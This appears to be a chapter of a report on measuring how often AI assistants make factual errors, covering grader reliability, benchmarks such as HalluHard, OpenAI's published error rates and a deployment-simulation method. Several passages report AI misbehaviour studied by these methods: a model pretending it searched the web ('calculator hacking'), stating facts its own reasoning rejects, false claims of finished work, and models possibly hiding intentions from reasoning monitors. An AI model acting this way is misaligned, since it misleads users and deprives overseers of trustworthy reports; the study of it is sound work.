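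Few studies report these figures for chat, but some 2026 tests cover similar AI output. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with people's on claims from AI search answers. The table shows two of those judges and three of the graders that Huang and colleagues ran on research reports in DeepFact. The DeepFact specificities are calculated from published accuracy, precision and recall. In both studies, a "false" claim is one that reviewers found unsupported.

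| Grader | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, using GPT-4.1 | *DeepFact* | 41% | about 80% |
| GPT-Researcher, using GPT-4.1 | *DeepFact* | 99% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | *DeepFact* | 92% | about 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | at least 91% | 100% (46 of 46) |
| GPT-5.2 | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | at least 91% | 98% (45 of 46) |

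SAFE rejected most of the true claims, so it would make an assistant look much less accurate than it is. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, would not have this effect, because it approved nearly every claim that was on topic.

The excellent results in the last two rows come from only 101 claims, about half of which Gemini had already labelled supported. Finding no mistakes among some 50 "supported" verdicts is compatible with a true error rate of about one in 17. In ordinary replies, where most claims get that label, mistakes at that rate could include a large share of the false claims. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) compared an automatic judge with people on 200 claims and reported a less favourable result. After reviewers rechecked 37 disagreements and corrected seven of the human labels, the judge still missed about one unsupported claim in three.

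Graders may also do worse on the claims that matter most, those that directly answer the question. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* tested six models on 1,738 claims from AI answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 labelled 77.0% of the supplementary claims correctly, but only 67.0% of the direct answers. All six models did worse on the direct answers, although the difference was statistically significant for only three.

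### HalluHard's results with and without search

HalluHard uses a grader with access to full sources to check replies from strong models. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In each conversation, a language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. The assistant has to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming, where the grader checks for software packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist.

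The table gives the share of claims that failed, except for programming, where it gives the share of replies that failed. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and sampled up to five claims per reply.

| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
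| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it in law, and Opus did slightly worse in programming. Search mostly eliminated invented sources. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share with content their source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A grader that checked only whether the cited paper exists would miss most of these failures.

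The benchmark measures groundedness in a cited source more than truth. A true statement with a faulty citation fails, so the 30% is not the share of false statements in Opus's answers. The questions are also deliberately obscure, and the average mixes a response-level rate for programming with claim-level rates for the other fields. The conversations are simulated, but, as in real ones, mistakes carry over. Across seven models, 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a first reply to a research question appeared again later.

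Two postgraduates validated the judge by labelling about 120 claims from ten research replies, which took around ten hours. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts. SAFE matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. In law, a person who reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions agreed with it 94% of the time on references and 86% on content. An error in every seven or eight content verdicts is small compared with a failure rate of 50%, but it would obscure a failure rate of 2%.

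Newer models have since replaced those HalluHard tested, and they aren't always more accurate than the versions just before them. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports on GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The October 29, 2026 version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

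### Why graders reach wrong verdicts

The simplest failure is that the grader doesn't find evidence that exists. In one of HalluHard's examples, an assistant cited a review article for the claim that leptoquarks, a hypothetical kind of particle, can contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE had only snippets describing a general review and rejected the claim. The HalluHard judge opened the article and found the passage. Missed evidence caused about half of the content verdicts that SAFE got wrong and the HalluHard judge got right.

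A grader that opens full pages still has to find the right passage in them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* measured this with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information" equal weight. GPT-5.1 scored 0.557 from memory, 0.776 with the deciding passage, 0.716 with a long stretch of the page, and 0.705 with extracts, including the passage, from up to ten pages. More searching doesn't always improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-Researcher a larger search budget, the cost per claim rose from $0.18 to $0.28 and accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.3%.

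Sometimes the page a grader finds is wrong. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that tramadol went on sale in 1967, and the user pastes the answer into a health blog. A grader that finds the blog will then count the assistant's own mistake as support for the claim. AI-written pages make this more likely, because one error can appear on many sites that seem independent. Ordinary search results can also mislead. Wu and colleagues had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, describe people and things mentioned in real chat logs. It did well on 150 of them without search, but 48 of those answers got worse when they made it search.

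An auditor can restrict the grader to approved sources. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* uses a list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, newspapers and listed companies. The list excludes blogs and two fact-checking sites that might have given away the answers. But a list of domains can't separate good pages from bad ones on the same site, or filter out AI-written text on an approved one. It also has to be rebuilt for each country. Approved sources don't guarantee an answer either. The paper's annotators had more than nine candidate pages per claim on average, but still labelled 29% of the claims "not enough information".

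The extractor can also drop a qualifier from a claim. If it drops "in England" from the claim about the £9.90 charge, the grader may find that prescriptions are free in Scotland and label the claim false. OpenAI guards against this by giving the grader the original prompt and reply.

But that context can bias the verdict. When the Japanese study added the question and the full answer to each claim, the share of claims that one open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled supported rose from 54% to 93%. The model was told to use the context only to work out what the claim referred to, but it apparently treated the surrounding answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected, though GPT-5.1's score when given the deciding passage still fell from 0.776 to 0.714. Better decontextualization would avoid the problem, but it depends on an extractor that also makes mistakes.

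Another common error is to treat a lack of evidence as proof that a claim is false. HalluHard's judge did this with a real American court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*. It found the opinion online but rejected the reference because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers in the citation. Some graders do this by design, such as the automatic verifiers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which count "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported.

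Counting unverifiable claims as false can greatly raise the reported error rate on obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked 20,092 claims from them. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims labelled true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share labelled false stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. Counting those as false would give an error rate of 44% for the obscure subjects instead of one below 2%. The paper concludes that the model was not asserting more falsehoods, only more claims that outside evidence couldn't verify. That goes too far, since nobody knows how many of the unverifiable claims were false.

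The remedy is to allow a third label, as OpenAI does with "unsure", and to require positive evidence for "false". But a third label leaves the claim unsettled, and an answer's style can affect how often it is used. Llama 3.1 405B scored badly on FactBench partly because it often used words such as "solid" and "well-known", which VERIFY tended to mark undecidable. The same grader can also count missing evidence against an answer in some cases but not in others. On legal questions, HalluHard's judge counts a citation as a failure if it is too ambiguous to trace, but not if the page fails to load.

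Some graders are too literal. HalluHard's judge rejected one reference because the assistant gave the article's last page as 644 and the publisher gave 645. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes a judge, Llama 3.3, that labelled claims false if they rounded a number at all, until the researchers instructed it to accept small differences. A general tolerance is hard to set, because "about £10" is a fair description of the prescription charge, but a patient's dose should not be rounded so loosely. Strictness about wording was also the main source of disagreement over content between HalluHard's two human annotators.

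The hardest error to detect is one that the grader shares with the assistant. Suppose both models have wrongly learned that tramadol has no effect on serotonin. The assistant says so, and the grader runs one search, finds a page that describes tramadol only as an opioid, and accepts the claim. OpenAI's public tests could have had this problem because o3 graded its own replies as well as GPT-5's. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's thinking version made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. If o3 failed to detect errors caused by its own misconceptions, the real improvement was larger. If GPT-5 had the same misconceptions, both error rates were too low.

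Using a grader from another developer should help. The tabular-data researchers added Llama 3.3 to a Qwen judge for this reason, and for 16% of the claims, at least one of the two did not give a verdict of true. Most of the cases they examined came from rounding and from how the data appeared in the prompt, not from false beliefs. Models from different developers still learn from much of the same web text, so the grader and the model it checks can share a widespread misconception, and a web search may return pages that repeat it. Adding false claims to the real ones would show whether a grader catches such errors, but only for misconceptions that the person adding them already knows about.

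## Error rates measured on real user traffic

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Both the models and the grader that checked their answers could search the web. OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3, both of which reason at length before answering, and gpt-5-main with its predecessor GPT-4o, both of which are faster models for everyday questions.

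The grader sorted errors into major and minor ones. OpenAI reported three numbers for each model:

| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because a model can make fewer errors simply by making fewer claims. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per reply, but its false claims fell by a larger percentage, from about 1.0 to 0.6 per reply if every claim was either correct or false. On the same assumption, the number for the thinking models fell from about 1.1 to 0.3.

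The two error rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal, which is surprising because a reply with seven or eight claims has that many chances to contain an error. If the errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one. Either most of the errors were minor, or they were concentrated in a few replies. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which, because its account of the test doesn't define "major" or give the share of replies with any error. Quoting last year's prescription charge is presumably a minor error, but it is less clear how the grader would classify an invented 50 mg dose.

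### Details missing from the August figures

To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims, and OpenAI judged that the grader was right more often than the people on the rest. Even so, the 25% disagreement rate is about twice the error rate of the worst of the four models.

OpenAI did not publish how many claims the people judged, how it chose those claims, or who the people were. All three affect what the 75% means:

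- With 100 claims, sampling error alone would put the agreement rate anywhere from about 66% to 83%.
- A random sample would consist mostly of true claims, many of them easy. A sample with extra false or disputed claims would probably produce more disagreement.
- A pharmacist and a general annotator could easily reach different verdicts on the claim about serotonin syndrome.

The people also saw only the claims that the grader had extracted, so their verdicts don't cover errors in statements it missed.

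OpenAI also doesn't report the number of replies graded, so an outsider can't calculate a margin of error for the main results. If OpenAI graded 1,000 replies, the 4.8% rate for gpt-5-thinking would have a 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 6.1%. With 10,000 replies, it would be 4.4% to 5.2%. The improvement over o3 is larger than the margin of error in either case, but neither sample would be enough to certify an error rate below 5%, because both intervals extend above that limit.

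OpenAI did not name the grader for this test, although it identified o3 as the grader for the tests on public questions. It also did not explain how it handled claims that the unnamed grader couldn't settle.

### The December figures for GPT-5.2

OpenAI measured accuracy on representative ChatGPT prompts again in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), lists the share of ChatGPT answers without errors. Subtracting from 100% gives the share with errors:

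| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Most of the improvement depends on search. Without it, the two models' error rates are within a percentage point of each other, so GPT-5.2 seems to have improved more at finding and using sources than at recalling facts. Both models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, so a user on a faster setting would probably see more errors. OpenAI warned that the models it used to detect errors can also make mistakes.

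These figures aren't directly comparable with the August ones. In August, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies contained a major error, and in December, 8.8% of answers from its successor, GPT-5.1, contained an error. GPT-5.1 may have been less accurate, but the December table isn't explicitly limited to major errors, and OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grader.

The claim-level figures differ in the other direction. With browsing, GPT-5.2's "hallucination rate", which in August meant the share of claims with an error, was below 1% in each of five subject areas. The August figure for gpt-5-thinking was 4.5% across all subjects. A more than fourfold improvement would hardly count as "on par", so either the five areas are unusually easy or the measurement changed. (The areas are business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and news. A question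 about combining two drugs belongs to none of them.)

Press coverage can add to the confusion by leaving out the unit. Techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, gives GPT-5.1 an average hallucination rate of 12.7%. That matches the share of GPT-5.1's answers that contain an error when it can't search. o3's rate from August also happens to be 12.7%, but it counts claims rather than answers, so a reader who compared the two would be misled into thinking that GPT-5.1 was no more accurate than o3.

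### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

For later releases, OpenAI turned to conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, an online catalogue of sourced claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind with two measures:

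- whether the new model's reply contains any factual error
- whether the reply repeats the particular error that the user reported

The largest model in that release, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often.

The two measures can give different results for the same reply. Suppose an older model told the user in Leeds that a prescription costs £9.65, and the user reported the error. A new model that quotes £9.90 but invents a 50 mg dose passes the second measure, because it avoids the reported error, but fails the first. A developer that published only the second measure could show steady progress while its models made new errors in place of the old ones.

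OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to errors and do not represent its traffic as a whole, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong overall. They are also an imperfect measure of improvement, because the conversations were selected for an older model's failures. If two equally accurate models each get 10% of prompts wrong, independently of each other, the new one will fail on only about 10% of the prompts where the old one failed, and will look ten times better. Having the old model answer the prompts again makes the comparison fairer, since some of its errors were due to chance, but its consistent errors will still be over-represented. OpenAI's test set comes from users of "prior models", and if many of them were using GPT-5.5, the comparison favours GPT-5.6.

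### Which errors users notice

A user's report costs the developer almost nothing, and sometimes only the user can provide it. In the sertraline conversation, only the patient knows the real dose and can report that 50 mg is wrong. Users are also well placed to notice errors that have quick consequences, such as code that won't run, a link that doesn't open or a different price at the pharmacy counter, but they still have to go back to the conversation to report them.

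Users will almost never report other errors. People mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer, so a patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together would have trouble noticing a wrong reply. If the assistant had put tramadol's launch in 1967, nothing in the patient's life would have revealed the mistake. Omissions are just as hard to notice. A patient who never hears about serotonin syndrome can't report the missing warning, and might blame later symptoms on something else. Users are also unlikely to question a falsehood they already believe.

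Some user reports are wrong. A user may remember the old prescription charge and report the new one as an error, or report a statement because they disagree with it, such as the claim that British doctors prescribe opioids too readily. Even a low rate of mistaken reports can matter because accurate replies are so common. In an invented example, 5,000 of 100,000 replies contain an error, users notice one in ten of these errors, and they report one in fifty of those they notice, which produces 10 correct reports. If users also report one in 10,000 accurate replies, they add 9 or 10 mistaken reports, and almost half of all reports are wrong. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't mention whether anyone confirmed the reported errors before using them.

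Counting reports therefore can't produce an error rate, and reports could fall just because the errors have become more convincing. Confirmed reports are more useful for testing graders. A random sample of 1,000 claims from a model with a 4.5% error rate contains only about 45 false ones, too few for a precise estimate of a grader's specificity (the share of false claims it marks as false). Reported conversations supply many more. The resulting estimate would probably be too high, though, because errors that a layperson can spot are often easy to confirm with a quick search.

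### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model will misbehave before anyone outside the company uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent de-identified traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
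2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader, here GPT-5 Thinking, check the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools.
4. After release, run the same checks on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, though the team did not replay all of them. About 700,000 were GPT-5.4's own conversations from two weeks in March, which the team used to check the forecasts for that model.

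These conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The team excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer API and the coding product Codex. It also excluded conversations with a file attached, such as a photograph of a prescription label. A certificate based on this sample could cover only the same part of user traffic. It would leave out Temporary Chats, which people may well use for their most private questions, including medical ones.

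None of the 20 categories is plain factual error, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that the same method could in principle estimate any property of a model's replies. An auditor could use a fact-checking grader in step 3 to estimate the error rate on realistic prompts before release. Factual errors are common enough to measure this way. They appear in several replies out of every hundred, while OpenAI considers the method unsuitable for behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Checking 10,000 replies with eight claims each would cost about $17,000 at $0.21 per claim, the price of batched checking in the DeepFact study.

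Replaying has drawbacks for this purpose. The saved part of a conversation contains the older model's replies, so if one of them includes a made-up 50 mg dose, the new model may repeat it. The method also tests only one reply and doesn't show how the user would have responded. Web searches during the replay may return different pages than they did in the original conversation.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show roughly how closely a replay matches real use. Across the GPT-5 series, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 11 categories, misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and the replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of them. Over all 20 categories, however, it was no more accurate on average than assuming no change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had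 searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI expects it can reduce.

Williams and colleagues also found that, for the typical category, rates varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. If factual errors vary in the same way, an auditor could measure noticeably different rates from one week to the next.

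### Why "Fabricated Facts" is not an error rate

One of the 20 categories, "Fabricated Facts", sounds like a measure of factual accuracy. In real traffic, GPT-5.4 produced it in 322 of every 100,000 turns, or 0.32%. In August 2025, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies contained a major error, about fifteen times that rate. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that ChatGPT became fifteen times more accurate.

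A reply counts as a fabricated fact if it presents something as true although the model's own written reasoning indicates that it isn't. The grader reads that reasoning and compares it with the reply. This is a test of honesty, and the definition doesn't require the statement to be false. Three versions of the sertraline reply show how the measures come apart:

- The model believes that a prescription costs £9.65 and says so. This is a factual error but not a fabricated fact.
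- The reasoning wrongly rejects 1977 as the year tramadol went on sale, but the reply gives 1977 anyway. This is a fabricated fact but not a factual error.
- The reasoning notes that the user gave no dose, and the reply refers to "your 50 mg dose". The grader might count this as a fabricated fact, or put it in a neighbouring category for presenting uncertain information as certain. If the reasoning never mentions the dose, the reply probably falls into neither category.

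The measure also works only if models write out their reasoning and do so candidly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may write reasoning that is harder to read or learn to hide their intentions. The measured fabrication rate would then fall even if the replies stayed the same.

The 322 is also uncertain as a measure of honesty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card says the grader for this category has lower precision, and a few false alarms make a large difference when the behaviour is rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest turn in 1,000, about 100 of the 322 would be false alarms. The replay had forecast 127, which was further off than GPT-5.2's rate of 268. The team had originally registered the GPT-5.2 rate as 74 because of a transcription error, which made the replay look better than it was until they corrected it.

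Two of OpenAI's honesty figures for GPT-5.2 show how much the result depends on the method. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, based on automated monitors that read its reasoning during tests before release. In the later study, seven categories involve misleading the user, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims of finished work. Their rates for GPT-5.2 after release add up to 909 per 100,000 turns, so at most about 0.9% of turns fell into any of them. The conversations and definitions differed between the two measurements, so neither figure is necessarily wrong.

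### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

All of these production figures come from OpenAI and describe its own models. The figures for Anthropic's Claude in HalluHard and for the models in Google's FACTS suite come from prepared test questions, so they can't be compared with rates from ChatGPT traffic. Outside audits are also harder because developers usually can't share their users' private conversations.

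Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, the public collection used in the WildClaims study, could replace private logs. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies for misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. On average, the WildChat rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. In the related study by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, versus 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. WildChat data also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

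The predictions were much worse for fabricated facts, the category closest to factual accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll list it among six categories they associate with agentic work, meaning longer tasks in which a model uses tools. The average error for those six was about 37 times as large as for the rest. A few extreme misses probably dominate that average, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11.

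One likely reason is the age of the conversations, which people held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 after agreeing to make them public. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Neither study checked whether the share of false claims in WildChat predicts the share in private logs. That would require running the same fact-checking grader on both, so an outsider would need a developer's help.

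WildChat is more promising for comparing developers, because every model can answer the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

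An auditor could run the same comparison with a fact-checking grader, preferably one from a company with no model in the test. The auditor would collect replies through each developer's API, but many API requests don't use web search, while ChatGPT has it on by default. In OpenAI's December figures, turning search off roughly doubled the share of GPT-5.2's answers that contained an error. An auditor who left search off would therefore measure a much less accurate assistant than the one people use.

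## Claims that depend on the user's private circumstances

The sertraline reply contained the sentence "At your 50 mg dose, that risk is low." More searching would not show whether this is true, because no web page records the dose that the patient in Leeds takes. Claims that depend on private facts come in four kinds, and what an outside checker can test is different for each.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a checker can test | What could settle it |
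|---|---|---|---|
| About the user's life | "You take 50 mg." | Whether the user said so | The user or the GP's records |
| About a file or email the checker can't see | "Your label says to take it twice a day." | Whether it fits what the user said about the file | The file |
| General, but dependent on an unstated fact | "The prescription will cost £9.90." | Whether it holds for each likely value of that fact | The missing fact, such as the user's age |
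| From the assistant's memory of earlier chats | "You told me in March that you take 50 mg." | Whether it agrees with the current chat | The March chat and, for the dose itself, the user |

A single sentence can combine several of these. Claim (c) contains both a statement about the patient and a medical conclusion based on it. If the assistant has a memory feature, the 50 mg dose may come from something the patient said last month, and a checker who sees only today's conversation would wrongly call it invented.

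### Testing a reply against the conversation

A checker can always compare a claim about the user with what the user wrote. If a reply gives the user's dose as "50 mg" and the user wrote "100 mg", the reply contradicts the best evidence available. If the user never stated a dose, "50 mg" is unsupported, though it could still be right by luck.

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) distinguished unsupported claims from false ones. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user, such as a job, a hobby and a pet, then asked them to do tasks like choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. A judge model decided whether each claim followed from the three facts, and used a hidden profile only to flag contradictions. On average, 41.6% of the claims about the user went beyond the evidence, ranging from 27% in the gift task to 58% in the home task. These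 tasks invite guessing, so the rate in ordinary chats is probably lower. Lucky guesses also count as unsupported, so the rate doesn't measure how many claims were false.

Answers about files are harder to check because the checker has less to compare them with. In one WildChat conversation that Joko and colleagues reproduce, a user pasted a link to a freelancer profile and asked how to improve it. ChatGPT drafted an overview in the user's voice, claiming expertise in lead generation and a solid understanding of Salesforce. A checker can confirm that Salesforce is customer-management software, but not that this person knows how to use it. OpenAI's traffic samples exclude conversations with attached files, so they leave part of this problem unmeasured.

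When the checker does have the text, the comparison still takes care. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, studied claims that an AI tool makes about conversations between customers and a company's contact centre. One example is "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage." The transcript is the only evidence, so this is a test of groundedness. Their annotators followed a method called Decompose, Decouple, Detach:

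1. Decompose. Break the claim into its smallest meaningful parts, such as "customer", "chose", "plan" and "specific".
2. Decouple. Separate concrete words, such as "plan", from words that interpret the conversation, such as "chose". Concrete words need an explicit mention. Interpretive words can rest on an implication, such as the customer's "Let's go ahead and make the change now."
3. Detach. Ignore what the words mean and check only how they relate, which here means checking that the dentist was the reason for the choice.

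The claim counts as factual only if every part passes. In the sertraline conversation, "You take sertraline" would pass, and "You take 50 mg" would fail. "You are worried about the cost" is less clear, because the user asked what the prescription would cost, but people also ask that when they aren't worried.

FECT's annotators had the same difficulty. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.28 without guidance and 0.58 with the method. Agreement rose to 0.82 after the team removed claims that people could reasonably judge either way. According to the published counts, the team removed 84 such claims, all about feelings or causes, and kept 410. An auditor of real traffic can't discard one claim in six for being ambiguous, so 0.58 is the more realistic figure to plan for.

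Shin and colleagues then tested 17 models as judges. The best, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.86 on F1, which combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of unsupported claims it caught. Written steps didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.83 with a simple instruction to 0.76 with the full method, which the team had formatted for o1. Today's models would probably do better, but all these scores come from the unambiguous claims, only 65 of which were unsupported. The transcripts were also synthetic, because the company's data rules barred it from publishing real ones.

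### Claims drawn from memory

To check a claim that comes from an earlier chat, the checker needs a record of what the memory software gave the model. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the model invented a figure such as 50 mg or got it from the software.

Memory systems often store wrong information about users. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these systems on long conversations with synthetic users. In one example, a user said that a new fascination with parrots had replaced an earlier dislike, and the system stored "Dislikes parrots". No system scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it stored. With the best system, 67% of answers to questions about the user were correct, 15% were wrong and 18% lacked the necessary information.

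Accurate memories can cause errors too. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models background on synthetic users seeking advice. The share of replies with invented information rose from 0–1% to 3.7–11.7%. They suggest that having a few personal facts makes a model more likely to invent the rest.

Finding the original chat would still show only that the user once gave their dose as 50 mg. If the GP has since doubled it, the AI's reply matches that chat but is false.

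### Who knows the truth about a private fact

The most direct way to check a claim about someone's private circumstances is to ask that person. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models for a biography of himself and marked the mistakes by hand. Thirteen models made none, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. A stranger could easily have found some of the errors, such as a wrong university for his doctorate. But when Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, only he or someone close to him could say that it wasn't one.

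Even with a perfect authority, counting errors has limits. The shortest biography had no errors, while the longest, which was eight times as long, had the most. An error rate per claim would have been fairer. Monperrus also gave each model only one try.

He then tested whether a model could do the marking instead of him. Gemini 3 Pro achieved an F1 score of 0.93, but it was working from a list of the errors he had already found. It could recognise those errors in other biographies but not discover new ones. The list also can't be used to check claims about anyone else, so 10,000 users would each need to review their own set of claims.

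Users can also be wrong about their own circumstances. A patient may confuse the strength of a tablet with the daily dose, and a tenant may never have read the contract clause that an assistant summarised. For such claims, the medical record or the contract is better evidence than the user's answer.

### Checking a claim conditionally

General claims that turn on a missing fact are more tractable, because a checker can test them under each possibility:

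1. List the unstated facts that could change the verdict.
2. Restate the claim for each likely value of those facts.
3. Check every version.
4. Label the claim true if all versions are true and false if all are false. Otherwise, leave it unresolved and record which fact is missing.

The sentence "In England, the prescription will cost £9.90" is true for a 45-year-old patient with no exemption but false for a 65-year-old, because prescriptions in England are free for people aged 60 or over. The user never gave an age, so the sentence is unresolved. However, the list of claims used so far records it as "A prescription item in England costs £9.90", which is true as a statement of the standard charge. The extractor removed the dependence on age by turning a statement about this patient into one about the country.

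Claim (c) becomes "If the patient takes 50 mg of tramadol with sertraline, the risk of serotonin syndrome is low." A pharmacist could assess that. Even if the pharmacist judged it true, the invented dose would remain a separate claim. The grader should be instructed to suppose that the dose is 50 mg and judge what follows. If it instead applied the rule from formal logic that "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, it would approve any conclusion about a dose the patient doesn't take.

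The weak point is the list of missing facts. Litvak and Liu wrote such lists by hand for 30 requests for advice, usually naming two or three facts per request that could make the advice unsafe. For someone who wanted to train for a marathon, one such fact was a heart condition. For the patient in Leeds, one would be whether they take another drug that raises serotonin. Each extra fact multiplies the number of versions to check, so three facts with two possible values each give eight versions.

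Recording which fact is missing helps the auditor decide what to do next. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) set an early precedent by labelling some statements "Impossible" to verify, such as "they voted for it" when nobody knows who "they" are. More searching won't resolve those statements, but asking the speaker might.

### How de-identification changes the verdict

Some private facts were in the conversation until the developer removed them. Suppose that on 10 May 2024 a 45-year-old with no exemption and a GP in Leeds asked about the cost, and the assistant answered, "Your prescription will cost £9.90." The charge had risen from £9.65 nine days earlier. Common ways of hiding the user's identity change what a checker would conclude:

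| Version of the log | GP's town | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Leeds | 10 May 2024 | True |
| Town replaced by a placeholder | PLACE-1 | 10 May 2024 | Unresolved, because charges differ within the UK |
| Town replaced by a realistic substitute | Glasgow | 10 May 2024 | False, because prescriptions are free in Scotland |
| Date moved back 30 days | Leeds | 10 April 2024 | False, because the charge was still £9.65 |

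Moving the date can also turn a false claim into a true one, as it would have if the assistant had quoted the old £9.65.

Conversation datasets commonly alter or mask personal details. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of real conversations with a companion app, shifts each user's dates by a separate offset and rewords every message. *CompanionBench* (2026) replaces dates with phrases such as "three days ago". For *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a collection of health-insurance calls, the team masked names, exact dates and addresses before the annotators began work. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95), but they could agree even if the masking had removed relevant evidence, because they read the same masked text.

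A direct measurement would compare fact-checking labels before and after de-identification. According to RealCompanion's documentation, the effect of rewording on its scores has not been measured because that would require the unreleased originals. The closest evidence comes from models answering questions. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced names, places and other details with numbered placeholders in 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a test of using retrieved documents, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 on medical questions. Their software also hid details that were not private, including "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. A similar tool could easily remove "Germany" from claim (a), which is not about a patient.

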